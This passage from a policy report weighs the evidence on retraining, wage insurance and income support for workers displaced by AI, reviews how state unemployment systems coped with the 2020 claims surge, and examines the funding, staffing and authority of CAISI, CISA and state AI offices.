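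Per Scholas has the strongest record of the four. In an earlier trial with 443 people, it raised earnings by 32 percent in the second year, according to Social Programs That Work's *Evidence Summary for Per Scholas Employment/Training Program for Low-Income Workers* (2025). In the WorkAdvance trial, however, the annual earnings gain shrank from about $5,500 in year 8 to $2,000 in year 10. The drop could reflect a real decline or chance. Both trials took place at the same site in the Bronx, so they provide little evidence on whether another organization could repeat the results.

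Project QUEST is slower and more expensive. It supports people through full-time community college courses for an average of 23 months, and its trial covered nursing and other health careers. *Why Do Sectoral Employment Programs Work?* (Katz, Roth and colleagues, 2021) reports that participants earned slightly less than the control group in the first two years, and that the gain was not statistically clear until year 4. A laid-off worker with a mortgage could not wait that long without other income. Social Programs That Work's *Project QUEST* (2024) reports that the gains lasted through year 14, although they were no longer statistically significant in the last two years. Participants who enrolled between the ages of 35 and 64 also gained, earning nearly $139,000 more than their control group over 14 years, according to the San Antonio Report, though that figure comes from only part of a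 small sample.

Katz and colleagues found that pay in the target industry explains much of why some sector programs do so much better than others. The St. Nicks program got more people into environmental remediation and pest control, but those industries paid about the same as the ones its participants would otherwise have worked in. Three newer healthcare programs with six-to-eight-month courses produced no detectable earnings gains within three years. They trained people for lower-paid jobs than Project QUEST did, and their participants got little more training than the control groups.

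Links to employers help a program notice when demand changes. Per Scholas taught computer repair and refurbishing in the early 2000s, moved to a wider range of IT skills in the 2010s, and raised earnings in both periods. It screens for people who can finish the course but aren't qualified enough to find a good job easily without it. Because screening comes before the lottery, it doesn't bias the comparison, but a program that admitted everyone might achieve much less.

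### Trade Adjustment Assistance

Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA) is the closest American precedent for helping people displaced by a specific economic change. Congress created it in 1974 for workers who lose their jobs because of imports or offshoring. It combines training with extended unemployment benefits, and its two main evaluations have conflicting findings.

*Estimated Impacts for Participants in the Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA) Program* (Schochet, D'Amico and colleagues, 2012) compared participants with similar unemployment claimants and found little benefit. *Can Displaced Labor Be Retrained?* (Hyman, 2018) points out that the workers lost their jobs just before the Great Recession. This put participants at a disadvantage, because they could spend two or three years in training and then look for work in a terrible job market, while the comparison group had started looking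 earlier. The two groups may also have differed in ways the data didn't capture.

The Labor Department assigned each application to an investigator, and some investigators approved more cases than others. Hyman used this variation to compare similar groups of laid-off workers who got different decisions by chance. Approved workers earned about $50,000 more over ten years, but their annual advantage had disappeared by the end. Hyman's explanation is that their new skills became obsolete. The advantage faded only in states where training was short.

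Hyman's method is more convincing because it doesn't depend on finding untrained workers who match the trained ones in every important way. But it measures the effect on borderline cases, and the benefit for clear-cut cases could be different. Two years of training at $10,000 a year and benefits at $15,000 a year cost $50,000, about as much as the worker gained. Hyman estimates an annual return of between 0 and 9.1 percent, and considers that a lower bound.

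### Wage insurance

Wage insurance pays part of the difference when someone loses a job and takes a new one at lower pay. Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA) offered it to workers aged 50 and over, covering up to half of their lost wages for up to two years without requiring training, according to the New York Fed's Liberty Street Economics blog. A worker who went from a $42,000 job to a $34,000 one could receive $4,000 a year.

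*Wage Insurance for Displaced Workers* (Hyman, Kovak and Leive, 2024) compared workers on either side of the age limit for wage insurance. Those who qualified went back to work sooner and earned more in total over the long run, mostly because they spent less time without a job. Their higher total earnings make it unlikely that subsidizing lower-paid work usually traps people in bad jobs after the subsidy ends. By the paper's calculations, the program paid for itself even on conservative assumptions.

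*Wage Insurance and Labor Market Trajectories* (Hyman, Kovak and colleagues, 2021), an earlier study of Virginia workers, suggests that wage insurance and TAA training may have similar long-run effects. If so, wage insurance is the better option, because workers don't have to give up two years of earnings to benefit from it.

The evidence comes from people around 50 who had lost jobs to trade, and the payments were small. TAA capped them at $10,000 in total and excluded anyone whose new job paid more than $50,000 a year. A software developer whose salary fell from $130,000 to $85,000 would have received nothing. Congress also let TAA's authority to accept new groups of workers lapse in July 2022, so using wage insurance for AI layoffs would require a new law.

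### Cash and shorter hours

Vivalt, Rhodes and colleagues tested unconditional cash in *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income* (2024). A lottery gave 1,000 low-income adults in Texas and Illinois $1,000 a month for three years and gave 2,000 others $50 a month. In the paper's first published version, the larger payment reduced labor market participation by 2 percentage points and work by about 1.3 hours a week. Recipients' own income, excluding the payments, fell by about $1,500 a year relative to the $50 group, and they didn't find better jobs.

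Recipients got $11,400 a year more in payments than the control group, so they were still about $9,900 ahead, not counting the earnings their partners lost by also working fewer hours. The cash did not help people advance at work, but it gave them more to live on, which is the purpose of income support after a layoff. Most participants had not recently lost a job, so the trial is only a rough guide to how laid-off workers would respond.

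Short-time compensation is meant to prevent layoffs. An employer that needs 20 percent less labor cuts everyone's hours by 20 percent instead of dismissing a fifth of its staff, and the state pays part of the lost wages. The best evidence comes from Europe. Kopp and Siegenthaler (2021) compared Swiss employers that officials approved for the program with applicants they rejected. The program prevented dismissals rather than delaying them, and the savings on unemployment benefits may have covered its cost.

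Giupponi and Landais (2023) also found that Italy's program saved jobs, but that when the fall in demand was long-lasting, the subsidies kept workers in weak firms and slowed their move to stronger ones. If AI permanently takes over a fifth of a call center's work, shorter hours only give the staff time to look for other jobs.

### Evidence on workers in AI-exposed jobs

Some recent studies look directly at people from AI-exposed occupations, though none assigned training by lottery. *How Retrainable are AI-Exposed Workers?* (Hyman, Lahey and colleagues, 2025) uses records of federally funded training from 2012 to 2024 to compare trainees with similar job seekers who received only job search help. For workers from highly exposed occupations, training was associated with earning about $1,000 more per quarter before 2020 and $3,000 more in 2022–24. The researchers attribute the gains mainly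 to moves into less exposed work. In another version of the study, exposed workers who trained for AI-intensive jobs gained 29 percent less than those who chose more general training (Lahey, Hyman and colleagues, 2025).

These estimates are probably too high. A gain of $3,000 a quarter is $12,000 a year, twice what Project QUEST achieved with nearly two years of support. The national trial made a similar comparison, between training and staff help, and found no clear gain. People who choose to train may be more motivated or have more savings than those who don't, and researchers can match people only on what the records contain. Lahey and colleagues also note that the gains came mainly from the most recent years, when employers were short of workers.

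*Did US Worker Retraining Reduce Participant Automation Exposure?* (2026) found less encouraging results in more than 23 million records from the same federal system for 2017–2023. Participants rarely moved into work less exposed to automation, and many returned to their old field. Their wages often rose, but people tend to enter these programs when their earnings are unusually low, so some of the rise might have happened anyway. One study measures exposure to AI and the other measures how routine a job's tasks are, but their disagreement is still a good reason not to base a large program on either.

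Neither study provides much evidence about what would happen to lawyers or financial analysts. The most common exposed occupations in the research on AI-exposed trainees included customer service representatives, cashiers and office clerks (Harvard Gazette, 2025).

### Whether the results apply to AI job losses

Most people in the trials were low-paid, and the TAA studies covered mainly factory workers. AI may displace people who earn far more. If an analyst loses a $110,000 job and finds one at $60,000, an earnings gain as large as Project QUEST's would recover $6,000 of the $50,000 loss. Professionals usually have more education and savings, so they may need less help to find work, but the trials don't show whether these programs would raise their pay.

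The successful programs were also very small. WorkAdvance offered places to 1,293 people over two years. If the job losses Goldman forecasts were spread evenly, AI would displace 125,000 workers a month. Training them all at Per Scholas's price would cost $12 billion a year. The two main federal programs for adults and dislocated workers together received about $2 billion in the year that began in July 2015, according to Mathematica. Even with enough money, it would be hard to find enough instructors, and enough employers who wanted to hire the graduates.

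A more basic problem is that these trials trained people for jobs that existed, and AI may leave fewer of them. A trial compares trainees with a control group, so it can show a gain even if the trainees took jobs that other applicants would have got. Katz and colleagues cite a large French experiment on job search help, which found that this displacement was substantial where unemployment was high but not where it was low. A wave of AI layoffs could weaken the job market enough to cause similar displacement. Per Scholas has also trained people for help desk work, much of which AI may be able to do. The smaller gains in years 9 and 10 of its trial are not evidence that AI has reduced the value of the training, because they mostly came before capable AI systems were available.

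Supporters can reply that these programs don't require anyone to predict which occupations will survive. Wage insurance applies to whatever job a person finds. A counselor can work from this month's vacancies, and a training provider with close ties to employers can change its courses, as Per Scholas did. Some evidence supports this view. Staff help raised earnings when unemployment was around 8 percent. Hyman found that in the areas with the highest unemployment, TAA made workers about 20 percentage points more likely to move to another local labor market and 28 points more likely to change industries.

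This reply is persuasive as long as there is other work to move into. If AI reduced the total number of jobs for years, wage insurance would pay nothing to people who couldn't find work, and counselors would have few vacancies to offer. Governments can't know which situation they will face. They could expand job counseling and try wage insurance now, since both have good evidence and don't depend on a forecast. They could also prepare longer-lasting income support in case jobs don't return.

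### Proposals that nobody has tested

Policymakers are also considering three ideas that have no randomized trial among displaced workers behind them.

Severance standards would require employers to pay people they lay off. The nearest evidence comes from Austria, where laid-off workers with at least three years in a job received two months' wages. Card, Chetty and Weber (2007) compared people just above and below that threshold. Those who got the money found work 8 to 12 percent more slowly, and their new jobs were no better. Severance can help a household through a layoff, but there is little reason to expect it to lead to a better job. It also doesn't help graduates who never get hired, and the evidence of harm from AI is clearest for young workers.

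Universal basic capital would give everyone a stake in assets such as company shares, so that people receive some of the income that AI moves from labor to capital. Replacing a wage would take a very large stake. At a 4 percent annual return, paying someone $1,000 a month would require $300,000 in assets. Alaska's oil fund, which pays residents a yearly dividend, is a partial precedent. Jones and Marinescu (2022) found that the dividend did not reduce overall employment, although more people worked part-time. The dividend is much too small to show what would happen if people relied on it after losing their jobs.

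The third idea is a fund that AI companies would pay into. Senator Mark Kelly of Arizona said in September 2026 that he would introduce a bill to create one for workers affected by the disruption, according to an AP story carried by Boston 25 News. A fund would settle who pays, but its effect on workers would depend on how the money was spent. It could go to counseling, which has strong evidence behind it, or to more of the training courses that showed no clear gain. If a collapse in the AI industry caused the layoffs, the fund's income might also fall just when workers needed it.

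States could start testing some of these options before a crisis. For example, a state could offer wage insurance by lottery to people laid off from AI-exposed jobs, including those under 50. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise from 60 to 65 percent in the share back at work after six months, the trial would need about 1,500 people in each group. A small state could take a long time to find that many, but several states could run the trial together. The National Governors Association's *AI and the Future of Work* (2026) describes a working group that already brings together governors' advisers from more than 20 states. The first employment results could be ready within a year of the last person enrolling, but learning whether the new jobs lasted would take several more years.

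## What the 2020 unemployment surge showed about state benefit systems

Unemployment insurance is the first help available to most people who lose a job. States would rely on it from the first week of any wave of AI layoffs, before they could expand counseling or wage insurance. The pandemic tested state unemployment systems with a surge in claims. Americans filed 11 million new claims in 2019, or about 210,000 a week, and more than 6 million in a single week at the peak in early spring 2020.

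### How unemployment insurance works

Employers fund unemployment insurance through two taxes. A state tax goes into the state's trust fund, which pays regular benefits. A federal tax pays for running the program, including its staff and computers. When someone files a claim, the state checks their past wages and asks the employer why the job ended. The person must then certify regularly that they are still out of work and available for a job. Regular benefits last up to 26 weeks in most states. If a trust fund runs out, the state can borrow from the federal government and keep paying.

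Federal funding for administration depends on the number of claims, so it shrinks when unemployment is low. It fell from about $3.2 billion in fiscal 2010 to $2.5 billion in fiscal 2019, a drop of 32 percent after inflation, according to GAO. States had cut claims staff while unemployment was low and couldn't replace them quickly. Arizona normally took six to eight weeks to train someone to decide disputed claims.

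### Late payments

The Labor Department expects states to make 87 percent of first payments within 14 or 21 days, depending on whether the state has an unpaid waiting week. Before the pandemic, 44 states and the District of Columbia paid at least 90 percent within three weeks, according to Route Fifty's *Unemployment Payments Weeks Late in Nearly Every State* (2020). From April 2020 to March 2021, 48 of the 53 programs missed the standard, according to the U.S. Department of Labor Office of Inspector General's *COVID-19* (2022). Nationally, states made 67 percent of payments on time in the first three months and 51 percent in the next three. At least 6.2 million people waited a month or more for regular benefits.

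The measure counts a claim only when the state pays it, so an April claim that a state paid in August made the summer figures worse. This probably explains some of the fall to 51 percent. The summer figures also omit people who were still waiting in August and people who gave up on applying.

Americans filed 11.7 million claims in March 2020, but only 1.7 million people began to receive payments that month, according to The Century Foundation, a progressive think tank. States had paid 47 percent of the 29.4 million claims from March and April. Some of the unpaid claims came from people who did not qualify. In Ohio, nearly half of first payments took more than 70 days, according to the Pandemic Response Accountability Committee, a federal oversight body.

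Congress also created three temporary programs in March 2020, which states had to build into their systems. On average, states took 25 days to start paying a weekly supplement, 38 days for benefits to the self-employed and others whom regular insurance excludes, and 50 days for extra weeks of benefits, according to the Office of Inspector General. The Labor Department replied that a "swift rollout" of a new benefit program would normally take at least 30 months. A wait of five to seven weeks would therefore be a good result if Congress passed a new benefit for workers displaced by AI.

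### Rhode Island and Florida

Rhode Island made 88 percent of its first payments of regular unemployment benefits on time in the year from April 2020, and Florida made 39 percent. Minnesota's official figure was slightly better than Rhode Island's, but it is probably incomplete because it covers only about 42,000 cases, while the state received 680,000 regular claims in three months.

Rhode Island's claims system was 40 years old and could not have handled the surge alone. *Delivering Unemployment Assistance in Times of Crisis*, by Angell, Gold and colleagues, describes how the state put a new cloud system in front of it within 10 days. The cloud system collected claims from the self-employed, checked their reported income against state tax records, and asked applicants to correct invalid bank details. It then sent clean claims to the old mainframe, which only had to pay them and keep the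 records. The new system took 10,950 claims in its first 12 hours with no reported errors. A second cloud system, for weekly certifications by web and phone, handled 74,830 on its first Sunday, 52 percent more than the old phone system had the Sunday before.

People who built the system, some of them Amazon employees, co-wrote the paper. The new claims system also served the self-employed, while the 88 percent figure covers regular benefits. The system probably helped regular claimants indirectly, by reducing the load on the mainframe. Rhode Island is also small, with about one-thirteenth of Florida's caseload. Although the state paid people promptly at first, it later froze benefits for thousands of people without notice or explanation, and agreed to new procedures to settle a lawsuit by the ACLU of Rhode Island.

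Florida had a newer system that officials already counted as modernized. The state's contract with Deloitte required it to handle at least 200,000 users at once, but the stress tests covered only about 4,200, according to a state inspector general's review reported by CBS News. The review found no evidence that the state had enforced the requirement. More than half of the 31 problems auditors identified in 2015 remained unresolved in 2019. According to ABC Action News, Deloitte says it met the contract because "concurrent" users are not the same as users who all act simultaneously.

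Florida's regular claims rose from about 73,000 in March to May 2019 to almost 1.9 million in the same months of 2020, so even a well-tested system might have struggled. The state nearly doubled its staff, but some callers still waited eight hours or more. On average, states with modernized systems launched the program for the self-employed only eight days sooner than other states. The number of claims a system has processed in a realistic test is a better guide to how it will handle a surge than its age. Florida's officials had no such test at the volume their contract required.

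### Speed and fraud

GAO estimates that 11 to 15 percent of pandemic unemployment benefits, or $100 billion to $135 billion, went to fraud. States had recovered $1.2 billion of it by May 2023. The Labor Department objected to GAO's sampling and said the model "likely overestimates" the fraud, according to Government Executive's *Pandemic unemployment fraud as high as $135B, watchdog says* (2023).

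Most of the evidence suggests that fraud was more common in the new program for the self-employed, which at first let applicants certify their own eligibility. In a sample from four states, the Office of Inspector General judged 22 of 98 claims in that program likely fraudulent, compared with 3 of 116 regular claims. California paid 88 percent of claimants in the new program on time, but only 59 percent of regular claimants. Skipping checks probably explains the difference. In a survey of the other states, 54 percent of those that replied had temporarily suspended some safeguards to pay people faster.

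Adding the checks back also delayed some payments. A Massachusetts claimant told GAO that she went without benefits from November to February while she sent in proof of her identity. Rhode Island's tax match suggests a way to reduce the conflict between checking claims and paying them quickly, because it automatically confirmed the income of 77 percent of applicants to the new program. A state can only do this quickly if its tax and labor agencies are already allowed to share data. Rhode Island's governor had to authorize the sharing by executive order during the crisis.

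In June 2026 the Labor Department warned states that it could withhold administrative money if they did not fight fraud, according to CapRadio's *US tells states to deal with unemployment fraud* (2026). The threat may push states to act, but withholding the money would cut funding for the offices that check claims.

### How to tell whether a fund is solvent

A trust fund's balance means little by itself, because large states pay out more than small ones. The usual measure is the average high cost multiple:

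(fund balance ÷ total covered wages) ÷ average of the three highest benefit-cost rates

Covered wages are the wages of workers in the insurance system. A benefit-cost rate is one year's benefits as a share of those wages. The three highest rates come from the past 20 years or a period that includes three recessions, whichever is longer. A multiple of 1.0 means the fund could pay about one year of benefits at past recession levels, which the Labor Department treats as the minimum a fund should hold going into a recession.

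According to the U.S. Department of Labor's *State Unemployment Insurance Trust Fund Solvency Report 2026* (2026), Oregon's trust fund held $6.95 billion on January 1, 2026, equal to 6.39 percent of covered wages. Benefits in the state's three worst years averaged 2.60 percent of covered wages. Oregon's multiple was therefore 6.39 ÷ 2.60 = 2.46, enough for almost two and a half years of recession benefits.

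California's unemployment trust fund held $20.5 million, or 0.0015 percent of the state's roughly $1.4 trillion in covered wages. In the state's worst years, benefits averaged 1.83 percent of wages. Dividing the first percentage by the second gives a multiple of 0.0008, enough to pay for about seven hours of benefits in a typical recession. This excludes the $21.4 billion that California owed the federal government. Subtracting that debt would lower the multiple to about −0.84. The state would need roughly $47 billion to clear the debt and reach a multiple of 1.0.

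Only 18 of the 53 programs met the minimum at the start of 2026, down from 31 at the start of 2020. State borrowing peaked at $54.7 billion in April 2021.

A solvent fund did not mean fast payments in 2020, however.

| State | First payments on time, April 2020 to March 2021 | Largest federal loan since 2020 | Average high cost multiple, January 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rhode Island | 88% | None | 0.90 |
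| Texas | 72% | $6.9 billion | 0.04 |
| California | 59% | $23.8 billion | 0.00 |
| Oregon | 53% | None | 2.46 |
| Florida | 39% | None | 0.81 |

The pattern is similar across the country. The 30 programs that never had a federal loan outstanding at the end of a month paid an average of 68 percent on time, compared with 65 percent for the 23 that did. An official who wants to know whether people will get paid next month should look at staff and computers rather than the multiple, which is a better guide to who will pay for the recession afterward.

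When a state leaves a federal unemployment loan unpaid, the federal unemployment tax on its employers rises by 0.3 percentage points a year. California employers paid 1.8 percent on the first $7,000 of each worker's wages for 2025, or $126 per worker instead of the normal $42. The rate for 2026 could reach 5.9 percent, or $413, but that includes an extra charge that the Labor Department has historically waived, according to Equifax's *Outlook for Potential Federal and State Unemployment Insurance Tax Rates in 2026*.

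The fund is also losing money without a recession. California expects to collect $4.9 billion in state unemployment taxes in 2026 and pay out $7.1 billion (Walters 2026, *Sympathy for Whoever Inherits What Newsom Leaves Behind*). The state taxes only the first $7,000 of each worker's wages, so revenue does not grow as pay rises. The Niskanen Center, a think tank, recommends setting the taxable amount at a stable share of a state's average wage. California employers and unions have been deadlocked over taxes and benefits since 2001.

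### What a well-paid worker gets back

California's maximum unemployment benefit was still $450 a week in June 2026, according to Walters. That replaces 15.6 percent of pay for someone who earned $150,000 a year ($2,885 a week), and 52 percent for someone who earned $45,000 and qualified for the maximum. Over 26 weeks, both would receive $11,700.

This matters more for AI than it did in the pandemic, because many of the occupations most exposed to AI are well paid. The benefit would not cover rent for many laid-off software developers in San Francisco. They are more likely to have savings or severance pay, but a long job search could use those up.

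California's low cap on unemployment benefits is paired with a low tax on employers. The state tax ranges from 1.5 to 6.2 percent in 2026, according to Bloomberg Tax, so an employer pays between $105 and $434 a year for each worker. Even at the top rate, it would take 27 years of tax on one worker to pay for one full claim at the maximum benefit. A broader tax supports higher benefits in the state's disability insurance program. Workers pay 1.3 percent of their wages into it, or $1,950 a year on a salary of $150,000, and it pays up to $1,765 a week, which would replace 61 percent of that salary.

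California politicians have discussed adding a benefit for workers displaced by AI. Walters argues they should repair the fund first. They could do both at once by taxing more of each worker's wages, but paying larger benefits from the current tax would increase the debt.

### Computers and staff in 2026

By May 2022, 31 states had modernized their tax systems, benefit systems or both, up from 23 in September 2019. Florida's experience suggests that this count is not a good measure of readiness.

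California is partway through a large modernization program. California EDD's *EDD Modernization Update* (2026) lists a simpler form for certifying claims, easier identity checks, and a chatbot that more than 99,000 people have used to look up their claims. People now click the help icon on the new form 54.5 percent less often. These changes should reduce calls and mistakes, which would help in a surge. But the list does not include how many claims a week the system and its staff could process before payments fell behind, which is the most important number for preparedness. In the same month as the update, with no recession under way, some Californians were struggling to get help from the agency as claims rose, according to CBS News' *California EDD faces surge in claims as residents struggle to get benefits* (2026).

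Money for staff remains tight. The Wisconsin Department of Workforce Development (2026) reports that the president's proposed 2027 budget would keep the state's administrative funding at about its 2026 level, which was $0.9 million less than in 2004 before adjusting for inflation. Computers can handle simple claims in large numbers, but disputed claims still need trained people. Minnesota officials calculated that the federal staffing formula would have required about 4,000 staff during the surge, which they considered impractical. A more realistic plan would be to train employees of other agencies in advance to take over the simple work, so that experienced staff can decide the difficult claims.

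### State budgets and high earners

The pandemic mostly spared state income tax revenue, which AI could reduce. Job losses in 2020 fell disproportionately on people earning less than the median, in restaurants, shops and travel, while most high earners kept working and paying income tax. In 2022 California had a budget surplus of nearly $100 billion, even though it had not repaid its unemployment loan, according to Fox News' *GOP bill targets blue state for billions in COVID-era unemployment debt*.

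If AI displaced well-paid professionals, a state could lose income tax revenue just as its benefit costs rose. Suppose a state collects 6 percent of a $150,000 salary and 3 percent of a $40,000 one. These rates are invented, but many states do tax higher incomes at higher rates. If 100,000 of the higher-paid workers lost their jobs for a year, the state would lose $900 million in income tax. Losing the same number of lower-paid jobs would reduce revenue by $120 million. The lost revenue would not directly stop regular unemployment benefits, which come from a separate trust fund, but it would affect schools, health care and any state money for extra claims staff.

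Stock pay at technology companies accounts for about a tenth of California's income tax withholding, so if it fell by half, withholding would drop by about 5 percent. Profits and share prices could also rise as AI replaced workers, so the state might lose tax on wages and gain tax on investments.

### Where the comparison with AI fails

The 2020 surge was far more sudden than the job losses in most AI forecasts. Goldman's forecast of 15 million displaced workers over ten years comes to about 29,000 a week if the losses are spread evenly. If all of them filed claims, new claims would be about 14 percent above the 2019 level, whereas in 2020 they rose to about 28 times that level. Most state systems could probably process the extra claims, but a recession that concentrated the losses in a few months would be more like 2020.

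Most of the pandemic job losses were also temporary. Unemployment fell from 14.7 percent in April 2020 to below 7 percent by the end of the year, as businesses reopened and called people back. Twenty-six weeks of benefits suits short layoffs, but a paralegal whose occupation is shrinking may need much longer. If AI put an extra 200,000 Californians out of work in a year and each drew the maximum benefit for 26 weeks, the cost would be $2.3 billion, about as much as the fund's existing annual shortfall. Many of those workers might still have no job when their benefits ended.

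In the pandemic, federal money covered most of these gaps. Spending on pandemic-related unemployment benefits reached an estimated $872.5 billion, compared with an average of $27.2 billion a year in the three years before. The weekly supplement, $600 at first, would have raised the California worker's benefit from 15.6 to 36 percent of their former pay. Congress acted within weeks because the cause of the layoffs was clear. It might take much longer to act on job losses from AI, because economists still dispute whether AI is the cause.

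A permanent federal-state program extends benefits automatically, but it responds to sudden increases in unemployment. Its basic trigger requires that at least 5 percent of insured workers be claiming benefits and that this rate be at least 120 percent of its average for the same period in the previous two years. If the rate rose slowly from 4.6 to 5.0 to 5.4 percent over three years, it would meet the first requirement but not the second, because 5.4 is only 112.5 percent of the earlier average. States can adopt additional triggers, and states that expect a slow rise in AI job losses could do so before the rise begins.

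## Audits and surveys of agency staff, money and authority

When unemployment claims surged in 2020, states were short of trained staff because they had cut jobs while unemployment was low. The offices that would deal with AI risks could face the same shortage. In late 2026, many of them had little money or staff for the work that laws and executive orders had assigned them.

Counts of staff and money show that an agency can't do a task more reliably than they show that it can. Covering one desk around the clock takes 168 hours a week, or 4.2 people working 40 hours each, before allowing for leave. An office of three can't do that on 40-hour weeks. An office of ten has enough people, but it could still miss an urgent report if nobody had trained the person on duty to recognize one. Florida nearly doubled its staff in 2020 and still made most first unemployment payments late.

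### CAISI's budget

CAISI, the main federal office that tests frontier models, received $10 million in fiscal 2026, the same as in each of the previous two years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. A House bill, H.R. 9363, which the House science committee approved unanimously in June, would write the office into law and provide $20 million a year. The bill's sponsor, Representative Jay Obernolte, expects the office to need closer to $100 million eventually, but he withdrew an amendment to provide that much, saying that nobody could yet know the right figure. Transformer reports that a House rule also limits the bill to a ceiling set by the Appropriations Committee, currently $20 million.

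Britain's AISI has far more money than CAISI, probably between $80 million and $90 million a year. Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) puts CAISI's budget at about one-eighth of AISI's, which implies about $80 million for AISI, based on CAISI's $10 million appropriation. Transformer puts AISI's budget at almost six times CAISI's, which implies almost $90 million. It counts about $15 million for CAISI because the office also has a $10 million loan from a federal technology fund to spend over two years.

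| CAISI funding | Per year | Share of AISI's budget, if that is $85 million |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Appropriation, fiscal 2026 | $10 million | 12% |
| Appropriation plus half of the loan | $15 million | 18% |
| House bill | $20 million | 24% |
| Obernolte's estimate of what it needs | About $100 million | 118% |

AISI has a little over three times CAISI's staff and nearly twice as much money per employee. The extra money can pay for outside help, such as the security company that worked with AISI on the Zero Energy network. Running models through a test like that costs little compared with designing it, so a small testing office probably lacks skilled people's time more than anything else.

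Money only partly explains why AISI has had more visible influence than CAISI. CAISI has some of the strongest technical staff in Washington, including Paul Christiano, who used to lead alignment research at OpenAI, but its leadership is unstable and it can't publish its assessments.

### CAISI's leadership and independence

Three people held CAISI's top job between April and July 2026. The White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after he started, partly because of the administration's hostility to Anthropic, according to Transformer. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned after three months. *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026) reports that an official described Fall's appointment as temporary from the start, and that the Commerce Department expected to name a new director within weeks. Arvind Raman, who runs NIST, became acting director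 and still held both jobs in early November.

In June, National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross and other officials told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments while agencies carried out Executive Order 14409, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. CAISI continued to test models internally but had not resumed publishing five months later.

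Members of both parties objected to the publishing halt. Senator Budd, a North Carolina Republican, asked the White House to let CAISI publish, arguing that its research helps companies that build models and benchmarks, in a letter released on June 30 (Office of Senator Budd, 2026). Representative Ro Khanna (2026), a California Democrat, asked the Commerce Department in August to justify the halt and the changes of director. He was especially concerned that the public was not seeing CAISI's findings on Chinese models.

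Keeping some results secret makes sense, because a detailed account of how a model broke into a network could help an attacker do the same. But AISI publishes its main findings, so security does not require withholding everything. The halt leaves state officials dependent on Britain for government test results on American models.

By November, the administration had also asked CAISI's staff to report informally to a White House office, according to two former officials who spoke anonymously to the Associated Press. Critics fear political appointees could change or suppress findings that the AI industry dislikes. Others think working closer to the president could bring CAISI more attention and perhaps more money.

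The second group has a point, because CAISI's tests apparently had little influence on the decision to take Anthropic's Mythos and Fable offline, and an office with better access might have had more. AISI is also close to the center of its government, since its chief technology officer advises the prime minister on AI. But AISI publishes, so outside experts can check much of its work and might notice if its conclusions changed for political reasons. CAISI is now close to the White House but does not publish its assessments. Publishing a short summary of each one, with the dangerous details removed, would answer much of the criticism even if the staff continued to report to the White House.

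### Legal powers and deadlines

CAISI also can't make anyone act on its results, and H.R. 9363 would mostly let it continue its present work, according to Transformer. The bill would make it harder for a future administration to abolish the office, and calls for a study of whether to move CAISI out of NIST and give it more powers.

A bill that Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced on November 10 would go much further, but would give the main role to the National Security Agency (NSA). MeriTalk reports that developers would have to give the NSA access to their most powerful models before release. The agency would have 30 days to evaluate each model, with a possible 30-day extension, and developers would generally have to carry out its recommendations before release. If the government missed its deadline, the developer could release the model.

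Under that rule, a shortage of staff would allow companies to release models without a finished review. Suppose that evaluating a model takes five specialists the full 60 days, and that four companies submit models in the same week. The NSA would need 20 specialists. If it had only 10, it could finish two reviews, and the other two companies could release their models without one. The deadline protects companies from endless delay, but Congress would need to fund enough staff for the busiest weeks rather than for an average week.

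### CISA

CISA's budget is about 260 times CAISI's, but it helps defend networks across the country. The agency shrank in 2025, when the Trump administration cut the federal workforce. Senate appropriators now want to rebuild part of it. Their fiscal 2027 proposal, released on November 12, would give CISA about $2.68 billion, $77 million (3 percent) more than in 2026. It includes more than $60 million to hire people for critical positions, which would pay for about 300 people at an assumed cost of $200,000 each per year.

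The proposal would also require CISA to keep at least 10 regional offices and a dedicated cybersecurity adviser for each state and territory. For a small hospital or water company, the adviser may be the easiest way to get federal help. But one adviser could not help a dozen hospitals restore their systems on the same day. Another $5 million would pay for test attacks, using AI, on civilian agencies' systems to find weaknesses before real attackers do. The results of those tests would be better evidence of preparedness than the number of people CISA hires.

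### State AI officers

In 2023, fewer than a fifth of states had a chief AI officer or someone with a similar title. By 2026, at least 46 had put someone in charge of AI, according to StateScoop's *As states move quickly to govern AI, dedicated oversight remains a challenge* (2026). The article describes a survey by the National Association of State Chief Information Officers (NASCIO), which published answers from 33 states and territories on November 17.

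| NASCIO survey finding | Share of respondents |
| --- | --- |
| State has AI policies or guidance | 97% |
| Agencies can submit proposed uses of AI for review | 83% |
| Officer covers all executive branch agencies | 72% |
| Officer can enforce AI policies | Just over half |
| Officer can set statewide AI policy alone | 44% |
| State has no dedicated AI budget | 56% |
| Too few staff is one of the biggest challenges | 75% |

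Nearly all of these states have a policy, but almost half of the officers can't enforce it. If a popular AI agent leaked personal data, those officers could ask agencies to stop using it but could not make them. Most of the posts are also easy to abolish, because a state's chief information officer created them by directive, without the protection of a statute or executive order. Three-quarters of the officers are the first to hold their job as it now exists, so they can't draw on a predecessor's experience.

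The survey relies on AI officers' descriptions of their own jobs, and people who run small offices tend to think they need more staff. NASCIO, which represents state technology leaders, recommends giving AI officers full authority to set and enforce standards. The states that did not answer may also differ from those that did. A larger limitation is that the survey mainly covers how state agencies use AI, so an officer with ample money to review chatbots might have no role in responding to a cyberattack or mass layoffs.

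Separate officials, usually called chief information security officers, defend state networks, and their budgets are getting tighter. In a survey by NASCIO and Deloitte (2026), 16 percent of these officers reported budget cuts, compared with none in 2024. The share whose budgets grew by 6 percent or more fell from 40 to 22 percent. Deloitte sells security services to governments, so it has an interest in the subject, but the change since 2024 is large. The officers named old computer systems, more sophisticated attacks and insufficient funding as their main obstacles.

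### Audits in Virginia and New York

Auditors, unlike surveys, can check a government's account of itself. Virginia's Joint Legislative Audit and Review Commission (JLARC), the legislature's watchdog, published a review of AI in state government on October 13, 2026. It found the state "falling short" in preparing to benefit from AI while guarding against its misuse (Scott, 2026, *JLARC*). The state's central technology agency, VITA, had unclear rules on AI and no guidance on assessing its risks (Mirshahi, 2026, *Virginia IT agency is ‘falling short’ in AI oversight, state watchdog warns*).

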